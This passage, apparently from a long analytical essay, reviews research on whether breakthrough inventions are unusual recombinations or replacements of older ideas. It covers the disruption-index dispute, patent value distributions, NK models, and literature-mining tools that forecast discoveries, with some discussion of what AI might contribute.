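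A separate dispute concerns papers that databases list with no references. For them N_b and N_c are zero, so a single citation gives the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) re-examined a 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which had found that science was becoming less disruptive. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the study's charts. When Holst and his co-authors removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 had some.

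In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the decline remains when such papers are excluded. Using the critics' preferred data, they found that average disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research, including millions of editorials and letters, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. The database used in the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, and it recorded the references correctly for 45 of those.

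Park and his co-authors have the stronger argument, and the critics seem to have softened their position. The title of the response that *Nature* printed, *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026), attributes only part of the decline to such errors. The dispute affects the claim that replacement is becoming rarer, but hardly affects the correlation between atypicality and disruption, because a paper without references has no pairs of references and so no atypicality score.

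### How the breakthroughs were chosen

The claim that breakthroughs replace older ideas rests mainly on two short lists. For the first, 20 scientists named papers they considered disruptive and others they thought had developed existing work. The interviewers gave them definitions and an example of each kind. A randomly chosen paper from the disruptive group has an 83 per cent chance of scoring higher on the disruption index than one from the other group. This is good evidence that the index measures what scientists mean by disruption.

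Li and colleagues then took the ten papers that scientists most often named as disruptive and treated them as examples of breakthroughs. A positive atypicality score means that a paper has unusual references.

| Breakthrough | Most-cited reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double helix (1953) | Triple-helix model of DNA | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Fractals (1967) | Paper on length, shape and area | 0.95 | −4.68 |
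| Chaos theory (1963) | Paper on convection currents | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Turing's machine (1936) | Gödel's theorems | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Small-world networks (1998) | Milgram's small-world study | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Transformer (2017) | Long short-term memory | 0.46 | No score |
| Topic modelling (2003) | Method for classifying texts | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Infants' arithmetic (1992) | Study of infants' sense of number | 0.36 | −3.12 |
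| Simulated annealing (1983) | Metropolis algorithm | 0.29 | 17.36 |
| Nash's game theory (1951) | Earlier book on game theory | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The scientists nominated these papers as disruptive, which partly explains their high disruption scores. They weren't asked about atypicality, yet five of the nine papers with an atypicality score count as atypical, two of them barely. About half of all papers counted as atypical by 2020, and the share was lower in earlier decades, when most of the nominated papers came out. The list therefore gives no sign that breakthroughs avoid unusual combinations.

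The second list is a fairer test because its compilers weren't asked for disruptive papers. *Nature*'s editors picked these nine landmark papers for the journal's 150th anniversary. All nine had positive disruption scores, and six scored above 0.3. Four of the nine were atypical. Disruption therefore seems to pick out famous papers much better than atypicality does.

But a high score doesn't always mean that a paper replaced earlier work. One of *Nature*'s landmark papers reported a planet orbiting a Sun-like star, and its most-cited reference was a survey of how often such stars have companions. Another reported the hole in the ozone layer, and its most-cited reference was about air movements in the stratosphere. Neither discovery replaced the older paper. Later authors could cite the new phenomenon without citing the earlier work, so the index may also reflect originations.

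The index can also miss breakthroughs. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, won him a share of a Nobel Prize. The paper scored −0.47, among the lowest 1 per cent, according to Lin and colleagues. A 1995 paper reporting one of the first laboratory observations of Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter theorists had predicted some seventy years earlier, also led to a Nobel Prize but scored −0.58.

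### Why new methods score higher than new theories

Erin Leahey and her co-authors found in 2023 that papers with new methods were more disruptive than average, while papers with new theories were less so. They studied 2,540 papers whose authors had written essays for a series on highly cited work. They suggested that methods are easy to carry into other fields and rarely change along the way.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 48,626 papers with at least 500 citations, which a language model had sorted into theories and methods. Methods averaged 0.032 on the disruption index and theories 0.013. Adjusted for field, decade and team size, the difference was about 5 percentile points. Theories were more atypical by only about 1 percentile point.

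This fits the evidence that many major discoveries depended on new tools. It may also reflect citation habits. A biologist who measures protein with a standard test usually cites the paper that introduced the test and has no reason to cite the chemistry behind it, even if the test never replaced that chemistry.

The researchers have also changed their minds about whether methods or theories last longer. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (2025), they concluded that methods are harder to displace, because disruptive theories appeared sooner after the work they challenged. The later version compares lists of the most-cited papers from one decade to the next and finds that theories stay on the lists longer. Both versions report higher disruption scores for methods.

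### Nanotube patents that opened new topics

*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015), the patent study mentioned earlier, provides better evidence that new ideas can come from familiar knowledge. It linked new topics with local search and doesn't use the disruption index. The study examined 2,826 American patents on carbon nanotubes and related molecules called fullerenes. These patents covered 2,384 separate inventions, since some inventions had several patents.

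A program sorted the patents' abstracts into 100 topics. Three nanotechnology experts then named the topics, which included batteries, X-ray devices and reinforced golf balls. Kaplan and Vakili counted 189 patents as opening a topic, meaning that at least a fifth of the patent's abstract belonged to that topic and the inventors applied within a year of the topic's first appearance.

Local search here means citing earlier patents from nearby and similar technology classes. Drawing on distant classes made a patent less likely to open a topic but was associated with more citations from later patents, which Kaplan and Vakili use as a measure of economic value. With other variables at their averages, a patent that opened a topic had a 7.2 per cent chance of being among the most-cited 5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for other patents. Drawing on distant classes therefore increased citations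 directly but reduced them indirectly by making a patent less likely to open a topic, and its total effect on citations was indistinguishable from zero.

Only 20 of the 189 patents that opened topics were among the most cited, so a study of highly cited patents would miss most of them. But a new topic isn't necessarily important, and this evidence comes from a single field, nanotubes, which was young at the time. Local search may be more productive when inventors have only just begun to explore a field's central material.

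### Nearby combinations are still combinations

These studies give some support to the conclusion that breakthroughs usually aren't combinations of distant ideas, but not to the stronger conclusion that they aren't combinations at all. Atypicality measures how far apart a paper's sources are, so a paper that combines ideas from one field in a new way can still score low. The disruption index measures what later authors cite, so it gives no information about whether a paper's components were new.

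Whether Turing's paper counts as a recombination depends on what one counts as a component. He modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper. He described machines by numbers, much as Gödel had done with logical statements, and adapted an argument that Georg Cantor had used in 1891 to show that some infinities are larger than others. Described this way, the paper looks largely like a recombination, even though its references were conventional. Someone who counts Turing's definition of computation as a component would call the paper an origination, and its disruption score of 0.71 doesn't show which description is right.

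An invention can also be both a combination and a replacement. Edison's bulb combined known parts and replaced gas lamps. This is harder to see with the microwave television, because the only things it could replace are its own two components. A bulb doesn't contain a gas lamp, so knowing what its parts are for doesn't help much in predicting what it will replace.

Kaplan and Vakili describe local search as narrow recombination and say that, in theory, every innovation involves some sort of recombination. Li and colleagues say much the same about creative thinking in the earlier version of their study. If that is true by definition, we can't learn anything about AI from it. But since both teams accept a version of this view, they were testing how widely people should search, not whether discoveries combine existing ideas.

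### Could AI replace dominant ideas?

Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI's large memory would help more with combining ideas than with replacing them, because replacing a theory benefits from forgetting. They think that compressing what one knows can produce a simpler theory. They therefore expect that adding AI to science without changing how science is organised would speed up the decline in work that replaces older ideas.

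In 2025 Li and colleagues added that language models learn which things occur together and predict likely continuations, which suits them more to extending dominant ideas than to contesting them. This worry is reasonable, because a model trained on the physics of 1985 would have had many statements in its training data that superconductivity was impossible much above 30 kelvin, and little evidence against them.

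But they didn't test whether any AI system could replace an idea, and some of their findings weaken the argument. They found that disruptive papers stay close to the topic of an earlier paper and cite conventional sources. A model's training data are richest in those areas, so it wouldn't have to connect remote fields. Language models also have to compress what they read, because they can't store most of it word for word. In the earlier version of the study, they allowed that future models might escape the limit if developers optimised them for displacement.

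Two of the ten breakthroughs suggest how this could work. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older kind of network called long short-term memory. Its central mechanism, attention, was already used alongside these networks. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that attention worked better without them, which the researchers could check by training both kinds of model and comparing the results. Simulated annealing, a way of searching for good solutions to complicated problems, added a schedule of gradual cooling, like that of hot metal, to an algorithm from 1953. This required no new observations of nature, yet it took 30 years. A system that could read the literature on both physics and optimization and run programs might have found it much sooner.

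Both of these were methods, which one can test by measuring how well they work. A new theory is harder to test because the old one may already fit the observations almost perfectly, as Newton's theory of gravity did before general relativity.

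## Whether the most valuable inventions are unusual combinations

An invention can open a new topic or replace an older idea without being worth much. For example, only about a tenth of the nanotube patents that Kaplan and Vakili counted as opening a topic were among the most cited. The argument about AI concerns valuable discoveries, and a small number of inventions account for much of the value.

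### How concentrated the value is

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on the returns that firms and universities earned from inventions. Depending on the set, the most valuable 10 per cent of inventions brought in between 48 and 93 per cent of the total returns. The overall return on even a large number of projects is therefore hard to predict, because it depends on whether they include a few big successes.

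The Pareto distribution, which Kortum used in his growth model, shows how this works. In it, the share of inventions worth more than x falls in proportion to x^(−a), where a smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is greater than 1, the most valuable fraction p of inventions hold this share of the total value:

share = p^(1 − 1/a)

To derive this, suppose the least valuable invention is worth 1. The top fraction p of inventions are then those worth more than p^(−1/a). In a Pareto distribution, inventions above any threshold are worth a/(a − 1) times that threshold on average, so the top group contributes p × p^(−1/a) × a/(a − 1) to the average value of all inventions. Dividing by that average, a/(a − 1), gives the formula.

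The top 1 per cent of inventions account for about 46 per cent of the value if a = 1.2, and about 22 per cent if a = 1.5. Scherer and Harhoff's range corresponds to a between about 1.03 and 1.47, if the whole distribution is Pareto.

This is why counting inventions can't show which kinds hold most of the value. Judged by technology codes, originations are less than 2 per cent of US patents. Suppose they are exactly 2 per cent and a is 1.2. They would hold 52 per cent of all the value if they were the most valuable patents, and 0.3 per cent if they were the least valuable. The count is compatible with both extremes, though neither is likely.

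Estimates of a vary a lot. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) found values around 0.7 for financial measures, such as patent holders' own valuations and Harvard University's licence income, but between 3 and 5 for patent citations. At 0.7 the formula breaks down, since it would give the top 1 per cent of inventions about 720 per cent of the value. The theoretical average is then infinite, and the observed average never stabilises as one collects more inventions, because a new one can always turn up that outweighs most of the earlier ones put together. At a = 3 the top 1 per cent would hold only about 5 per cent of the total, so citations are spread far more evenly than money.

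The exact shape of the tail is also uncertain. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997) used holders' valuations of German patents from 1977 that had run for their full term, and found that a lognormal distribution fitted them better than a Pareto. The choice of distribution matters a great deal in Jones's growth model but less here, because the most valuable of these patents still accounted for a large part of the total value.

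Newer estimates infer a patent's value from how the company's share price moves in the few days after it receives the patent. Across 1.8 million American patents, the median estimate is about $3 million in 1982 prices and the average is about $10 million, while one patent in a hundred exceeds $121 million. These figures and the other percentiles imply that the top 10 per cent of patents hold at least 37 per cent of the value. The true share is probably higher, because Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in simulations that the method makes values look more equal than they are (*Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, 2024).

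### Lower averages and more variation

When a few inventions account for most of the value, a type of invention that usually has little value can still produce the best ones. Suppose ten ordinary projects each produce 5 units of value, while nine of ten unusual projects produce nothing and the tenth produces 40. The unusual projects average only 4 units each, but they include the most valuable invention.

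Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, argued that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components and combinations produce inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Patent citations confirmed that new combinations had more variable results, but not his expectation that familiar components would make results more predictable. Beyond a certain point, the more inventors had already used a component, the more variable the results became.

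Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, found that in 26 years of American biotechnology patents, new combinations of familiar components were more useful on average, more likely to be breakthroughs and less likely to fail. So inventors in this field didn't have to accept lower average usefulness to get a better chance of a breakthrough. Biotechnology may be unusual, perhaps because it was young enough that many good combinations were still untried.

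The argument about AI depends on this kind of combination, because the existing record contains plenty of information about familiar components. But Arts and Veugelers also found that inventors were less likely to use very familiar components in new combinations, a tendency they call a familiarity trap. A model trained on the same inventors' patents could pick up this tendency too.

### New combinations and new sources of knowledge

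Verhoeven and colleagues separated new combinations from new sources of knowledge in data on 5.3 million inventions with patent applications from 1980 to 2011. They used the International Patent Classification, which has roughly 8,000 groups, and counted an invention as a new combination if it belongs to two groups that no earlier invention had combined. An invention has a new technological source if it cites a patent from a group that earlier inventions in its own group had never cited. It has a new scientific source if it cites work from a scientific field that those earlier inventions had never cited.

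One of their examples is the oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard researchers genetically altered to be prone to cancer. Its patents belong to eight groups, which make 28 pairs. Four of these pairs were new, including one between methods for animal reproduction and genetic engineering. Ten of its 64 links to earlier technological knowledge and 21 of its 40 links to earlier scientific knowledge were also new. Only about 0.3 per cent of all inventions were new in all three ways.

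After adjusting for field, year and other differences, Verhoeven and colleagues found that inventions with a new combination received about 9 per cent fewer citations on average than those without one, but their citation counts varied more. This matches Fleming's account. Only inventions that were new in all three ways received more citations on average than inventions that weren't new in any way, about 5 per cent more.

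The differences were much larger among the most successful inventions. The table compares each group's odds of two kinds of success with the odds for inventions that weren't new in any of the three ways. About one invention in 200 had an extreme citation count, meaning one at least five standard deviations above the average for its field and year. For the R&D 100 awards, a panel of technical experts chooses about 100 new products a year for *R&D Magazine*.

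| What is new | Odds of an extreme citation count | Odds of an R&D 100 award |
|---|---|---|
| Combination only | 1.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Technological source only | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Scientific source only | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Combination and technological source | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Technological and scientific sources | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| All three | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

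Measured by citations, a new combination has little effect by itself, and the evidence for even that small effect is weak. Inventions with new scientific and technological sources but no new combination did better than those with a new combination and a new technological source. The science itself may have been old, but the result suggests that the knowledge an invention draws on matters at least as much as how unusual its combination of technologies is.

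Most of the top inventions are still not of this kind, despite the higher odds. Inventions that were new in all three ways made up only 5 per cent of those with extreme citation counts, and about 41 per cent of those with extreme counts weren't new in any of the three. Among the extremely cited inventions that belonged to at least two groups, 78 per cent had no new combination. Even among inventions that were new in all three ways, only 8 per cent had extreme citation counts.

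These figures cover only unusual combinations, and recombinations of all kinds could make up a much larger share of the extreme group. The definition counts new pairs but not new sets of familiar pairs, and its technology groups are about 20 times coarser than the American technology codes. Verhoeven and colleagues avoided the American codes partly because almost half of all patents would then have counted as new.

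For awards, by contrast, a new combination by itself goes with by far the highest odds. But only 25 of the winning patents had a new combination, so the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. If the contrast with citations is real, one explanation is that judges see a finished product in the year it comes out, whereas citations reflect what later inventors could build on.

### How inventors reach remote combinations

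Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020), in *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, looked at inventions that were less similar to earlier ones. They called a patent an outlier if its set of technology codes differed from every existing patent's set by at least two codes. Of the 1,535,878 American patents they studied from 1990 to 2000, 120,957 were outliers, or about 8 per cent. The most unusual patent differed from the most similar existing one by 18 codes.

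Outliers received 20.8 citations on average and other patents 17.0. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) also reports that highly novel patents received more citations over five years. Neither comparison adjusts for differences such as field, and 13 per cent of the outliers were in one miscellaneous category of chemistry, compared with 8 per cent of other patents. In Verhoeven and colleagues' data, inventions with new combinations also had slightly more citations than others before adjustment, but fewer after it. The outliers' advantage of 3.8 citations is therefore weak evidence that being remote makes an invention more useful, and because it is a difference between averages, it provides little information about the most valuable inventions.

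To find out how people arrive at such inventions, Kneeland and colleagues tried to trace the inventors of the 30 most remote patents and held ten interviews about nine of those patents. They describe three routes, which inventors can combine.

Some inventions look like leaps because the inventors took many small steps and didn't patent the ones in between. Costas Karatzas, for example, helped to develop goats whose milk contains the protein in spider silk. In 1993, his colleague Jeffrey Turner had isolated the cells that produce milk. Their team licensed a way to clone the silk gene and moved from cells in a dish to mice and then to goats. The first goats were born in 1999. The more silk protein the goats made, the less milk they gave, so the company had to keep a larger herd.

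Inventors can also reason from scientific theory that something should work, even if nobody has tried anything like it. When biologists learned that bacteria defend themselves by cutting DNA with CRISPR-Cas9, Feng Zhang reasoned that the system could also edit the genes of more complex organisms, including humans, but he then had to prove it in the laboratory.

The third is distant recombination, often by people with unusual backgrounds. One interviewee, Jason Gestwicki, said his training differed from that of most people in his field. He worked on a way of detecting glucose that began partly by luck, when a colleague noticed that an instrument was giving a negative signal. The team repeated the experiment several times before they believed the result.

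A model that had read everything could in principle use scientific reasoning or distant recombination, though somebody would have to test the results. Long search paths are harder for it, because each step depends on the result of the one before, and many of those results are missing from the existing record. Kneeland and colleagues couldn't measure how common such paths are, because they leave few traces in patents.

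The interviews also covered the most unusual inventions, which may not be the most valuable. Nexia Biotechnologies, the company behind the goats, went bankrupt in 2009 without reaching commercial production.

Schoenmakers and Duysters (2010), in *The technological origins of radical inventions*, started instead with successful inventions and looked at what they drew on. From about 300,000 European patents filed between 1989 and 1993, they took 74 that had received at least 20 citations within five years. They called these radical and compared them with 83 others.

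The radical patents cited an average of 2.55 earlier patents, compared with 1.27 for the others. They also cited patents from more sectors, an average of 1.18 compared with 0.75, and the patents they cited were about 11 months newer. Schoenmakers and Duysters conclude that radical inventions rely more on existing knowledge than other inventions do, contrary to the view that they have few predecessors.

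This is good evidence that highly cited inventions rarely arise without building on earlier ones, but weaker evidence that they combine more fields. A patent that cites twice as many others will usually cite patents from more sectors by chance, and the radical patents cited fewer sectors per reference. The whole pattern could also arise because busy fields have both more earlier patents to cite and more later inventors who might cite a new one. A patent that cites many others may also contain a component that none of them had.

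### Citations, share prices and expert lists

All of these studies except the comparison with awards measure value by citations, which has some justification. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, asked patent holders what 964 inventions were worth, and the more valuable ones had more citations. But citations don't reliably indicate the value of an individual patent. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in an aeroplane's toilet queue. The patent's 21 citations put it in the top fifth for its year, yet IBM stopped paying to renew it.

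Arora and colleagues explain that citations mainly measure an invention's technical influence, while share prices measure what a patent is worth to its owner. The two can differ widely, because an invention that helps a whole industry may earn its inventor very little.

The usual method of estimating patents' monetary value from share prices is poorly suited to comparing kinds of patents. It assumes that the values of all a company's patents from the same year come from a single distribution. It also divides the gain equally when a company receives several patents on one day, so a brilliant patent and a useless one get the same estimate. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, add that the error is negatively correlated with the true value, so the method tends to underestimate the most valuable patents.

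Arora and colleagues gave patents that cite scientific literature their own distribution of values and found that they were consistently worth more than other patents. The usual method, which doesn't separate them, had given mixed results. The finding fits the evidence that new scientific sources are associated with extreme citation counts, although citing science isn't the same as being first to cite a field. A test of whether new combinations are worth more would need the same correction. Teng estimated the premium for drugs with new functional groups partly from share prices, so his estimate could also be too low for this reason.

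Expert lists avoid both problems but introduce hindsight. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, used 105 patents by members of the US National Inventors Hall of Fame to find out what such inventions have in common. They gave every American patent from 1982 to mid-2015 a percentile within its industry for three things: its citations after five years, the number of new combinations of keywords in its text, and its disruption index. They then combined the three percentiles, written as G and running from 0 to 1, into one score:

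score = (w₁G₁^σ + w₂G₂^σ + w₃G₃^σ)^(1/σ)

The weights w add up to 1, and σ determines whether a high percentile on one measure can make up for a low one on another. If σ is 1, the score is a weighted average, so a patent with percentiles of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.75 with equal weights. If σ is a large negative number, the score is close to the lowest of the three, here 0.40. The Hall of Fame patents fitted the second case. By this measure, an invention has to be influential, novel and disruptive to count as paradigm-shifting, and only 0.2 per cent of patents scored at least 0.90.

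The result suggests that unusual combinations matter more for fame than for citations alone. But the sample is small, and the Hall of Fame admitted the inventors almost 20 years after their patents on average, when people knew how the inventions had turned out. Ashouri and colleagues also don't measure economic value. And their measure of novelty can't separate recombinations from originations, because a patent that introduces a new word presumably also creates many new combinations of words.

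Even for famous inventions, novelty depends on how one measures it. The table compares Verhoeven and colleagues' codes with Ashouri and colleagues' percentiles for three patents, all in the top 2 per cent of their industries by citations. The lab on a chip separates the chemicals in tiny samples.

| Patent | New pairs of codes | Percentile for new wording | Percentile for disruption | Combined score |
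|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 8 of 28 | 81st | 97th | 0.81 |
| 3D printing | 31 of 91 | 95th | 88th | 0.88 |
| Lab on a chip | 4 of 55 | 57th | 13th | 0.13 |

All three count as new combinations when judged by their codes. The lab on a chip is barely more novel than a typical patent when judged by its wording, and its low disruption index gives it a very poor combined score. Yet it was among the most cited patents in its industry, and its inventors won an R&D 100 award for it.

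## Finding the combinations that work

Some of the most valuable inventions are unusual combinations, but almost all unusual combinations are worthless. Agrawal and colleagues assume in their growth model that most possible combinations have no value and that people have already found many of those that do. A trained model that can produce any combination therefore needs a way to find the good ones. How much the record of past combinations helps depends on how strongly the components affect each other.

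### When parts depend on each other

Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who introduced the adjacent possible, also developed the NK model. He first used it to study how genes act together. In this model, a design has N parts, and each part comes in two versions. How well a part works depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The quality of the whole design is the average of how well its parts work.

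Suppose a machine has three parts, and an engineer has an old and a new version of each. If K is 0, the parts don't affect each other. Say each old part contributes 0.6 and each new part 0.9.

If K is 1, each part also depends on one other part. The first depends on the second, the second on the third, and the third on the first. Say a part contributes 0.6 if it and the part it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, and 0.3 if they don't match. With one new part, two of the three parts don't match the part they depend on, so the quality is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4.

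| New parts in the machine | Quality if K = 0 | Quality if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The best design is the same in both cases. But when K is 1, an engineer who tries one new part at a time finds that every change makes the machine worse. Someone who read the engineer's notes would see three failures and might reasonably conclude that the new parts were no good. A model trained on the notes could make the same mistake.

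In the full model, the contributions are N × 2^(K+1) random numbers. A machine with 20 parts has 40 contributions if K is 0, 160 if K is 2, and about 21 million if K is 19. When K is 19, changing any part changes every contribution, so testing one design gives no information about the others. Jones makes the same assumption when he treats the productivity of each recipe as an independent draw.

An engineer who changes one part at a time can also get stuck in many more places. Each design has 20 neighbours that differ by one part. If each design's quality is independent of the others', a design has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all its neighbours. About 50,000 of the million or so possible designs therefore can't be improved by any single change, and most of them are far from the best.

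Kneeland and colleagues describe technology as a landscape in which earlier patents act as guideposts, so inventors can search well-explored areas more efficiently. This works when similar designs have similar quality, which is more likely when K is low. The alternative is a long jump to a distant design, chosen at random in Kauffman's original version.

### Interdependent components in patents

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, tested these ideas on about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They couldn't observe how strongly components affect each other, so they inferred it from how easily each technology code had combined with others in the past. For each code, they divided the number of different codes it had appeared with by the number of earlier patents that included it. If two codes each appeared in 100 patents, one with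 50 partners would score 0.5 and one with 5 partners would score 0.05. A patent's interdependence is 1 divided by the average score of its codes, so it would be 2 if all its codes scored 0.5 and 20 if they all scored 0.05.

Patents with intermediate interdependence received the most forward citations. This fits the NK model if combining components that hardly interact gains little, while good combinations of components that interact very strongly are too hard to find. But a patent code may also have been combined with few others because nobody has tried more, so the measure partly reflects inventors' habits.

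In *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004), Fleming and Sorenson found that patents drawing on scientific literature had the greatest advantage when their components were strongly interdependent, and a much smaller one when components combined easily. This difference is hard to explain by saying that inventors who cite science have better laboratories, because those should help with easy combinations too.

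Fleming and Sorenson think science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations and gives them a reason to continue after failures. The engineer with three failed tests, for example, might try all the new parts together if a theory explained why mismatched parts work badly. A model that has learned such theories from the existing record could do the same. Where no theory exists, it would have to rely on patterns in what people have already tried.

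### Connecting two literatures

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson found a useful combination by reading medical papers. Some linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold, to high blood viscosity. Others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. According to *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023), this idea was unlikely to come from either field because neither had a scientist in a position to make the connection.

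A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped people with primary Raynaud's syndrome tolerate cold, but not people whose symptoms came from another disease. Swanson had published his proposal before the trial, so hindsight can't explain his success. He had found a good combination in the existing literature that nobody had noticed before.

But Swanson chose this link himself and had no baseline to compare it with, so we can't get a hit rate from this case. If a disease is linked to 100 changes in the body, and each change to 100 substances, there are up to 10,000 such chains. Even several successes wouldn't show how many of the others would lead to a treatment.

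### Predicting materials from abstracts

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, automated a similar kind of search. They used Word2vec, a program that represents each word by a list of numbers (200 in this case) and adjusts them to predict which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. The researchers trained the program on 3.3 million abstracts without giving it any rules of chemistry. The five materials whose numbers were closest to those of lithium cobalt oxide, which is used in batteries, were all materials for the same part of a lithium-ion battery.

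The team then looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Some materials had numbers close to those for "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned the material and that word together. One was a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium. Its name was likely to appear near "chalcogenide" and "band gap", and many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides with a band gap. The program was in effect following many of Swanson's chains at once.

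"Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature" tested its method as a forecast by training 18 versions of the model on abstracts from before different cut-off years between 2001 and 2018. Each version ranked the materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers were on average eight times as likely to have studied a material from the top 50 as one chosen at random from the unstudied materials, and three times as likely as one chosen at random from those with a band gap. The second baseline is fairer, because a specialist would already know to look for a band gap.

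Three of the top five materials from the version with a 2009 cut-off later appeared in the literature as thermoelectrics. One of them, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, was first reported in 2012 and is among the best thermoelectrics known. Nobody had studied the remaining two of the five by 2019, and both contain expensive or toxic elements.

Tshitoyan and his co-authors also checked whether the predicted materials were likely to be good thermoelectrics by calculating their power factor, which partly determines efficiency. The top ten predictions averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the unstudied candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is better evidence of value than a count of later papers, but the calculations are only a rough guide, since their rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.31. The program's own ranking correlated better with measurements,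 at 0.59 across 83 materials, though its training data may have included reports on some of them.

The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) calls this work the defining demonstration of the approach and describes a similar result from half a million papers on polymers. It also notes that such programs give each word a single list of numbers regardless of context, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" would have the same list.

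### Forecasting what scientists will study

Sourati and Evans used the same materials data but replaced most of the text with information about who had written about what. Their program starts from a property, such as thermoelectricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. It then picks an author or material from that paper, finds another paper with the same author or material, and repeats the process. These random walks imitate how scientists come across ideas by reading and talking to colleagues. The program predicts that the materials most closely connected to the property will turn out to have it.

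This method made 50 predictions for each of three properties, with a literature cut-off of 2001, and by the end of 2018 it had been right about twice as often as Word2vec. In a test on 100 diseases and about 4,000 approved drugs, with the same cut-off, its hit rate was 43 per cent higher than Word2vec's. The gap was largest for COVID-19. Two versions of the method used only literature from before 2020, and 36 and 38 per cent of the treatments and vaccines they predicted entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for Word2vec.

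Part of the improvement came from discarding vague words, since the program still did much better than Word2vec on the energy materials without author data. It could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, an average of 40 per cent published such a discovery within a year.

Mario Krenn and colleagues have made similar forecasts for whole fields. They draw networks in which each point is a concept, and link two concepts once the title or abstract of a paper mentions both. Krenn and Zeilinger (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, did this for 6,368 concepts in quantum physics, using 750,000 papers. They trained a neural network on how past links had formed and used it to rank the unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked within five years.

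They measured success by the AUC, the chance of ranking a pair that later became linked above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With a cut-off of 2012, the network scored 0.85 on links formed by 2017. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) compared ten methods on 64,719 concepts from AI research, using data from one, three or five years earlier to forecast links in 2021. The best score was 0.93, rising above 0.995 for pairs that at least three papers would later connect.

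These scores are impressive, but a method with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the pairs it picks, because only about 1 to 3 per cent of the unlinked pairs in the AI network became linked. Suppose 100 pairs out of 10,000 become linked, and a method picks 80 of them along with a tenth of the other 9,900. Its AUC could be around 0.9, yet only 80 of its 1,070 picks, or about 7 per cent, would be right.

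A new link can also mean very little. The ten most connected concepts in the AI network include "real world" and "experimental result", and the first paper to mention one of these alongside some technique hasn't necessarily combined anything. This is again the problem of grain, since the forecasts are only as meaningful as the list of concepts.

### Predicting attention and predicting value

Berkeley Lab, where the Word2vec study was done, quotes one of the study's researchers as saying the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". But in the historical tests, a prediction counts as correct only if people later studied the combination. Scientists may study a bad combination because it is fashionable, or ignore a good one for decades.

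In the COVID-19 test, a drug counted as a hit once it had enough support for a clinical trial, whether or not it worked. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, entered many trials, and the large ones found that it didn't help patients in hospital. The error can also go the other way. The two materials with expensive or toxic elements counted as misses, although nobody had shown that they were poor thermoelectrics.

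Sourati and Evans also found that scientists usually discovered a material's property sooner when more of the experts on that property already knew the material. Their program did well partly because it identified where many researchers were already working. That helps predict what scientists will do next but is little help in judging whether they are choosing well.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to get closer to predicting a combination's value by forecasting its citations. They trained a neural network on pairs of concepts in optics and quantum physics that nobody had linked by 2016, using the citations those pairs had gained by 2019. They tested it on 2019 to 2022, and its AUC was above 0.9 for most citation thresholds.

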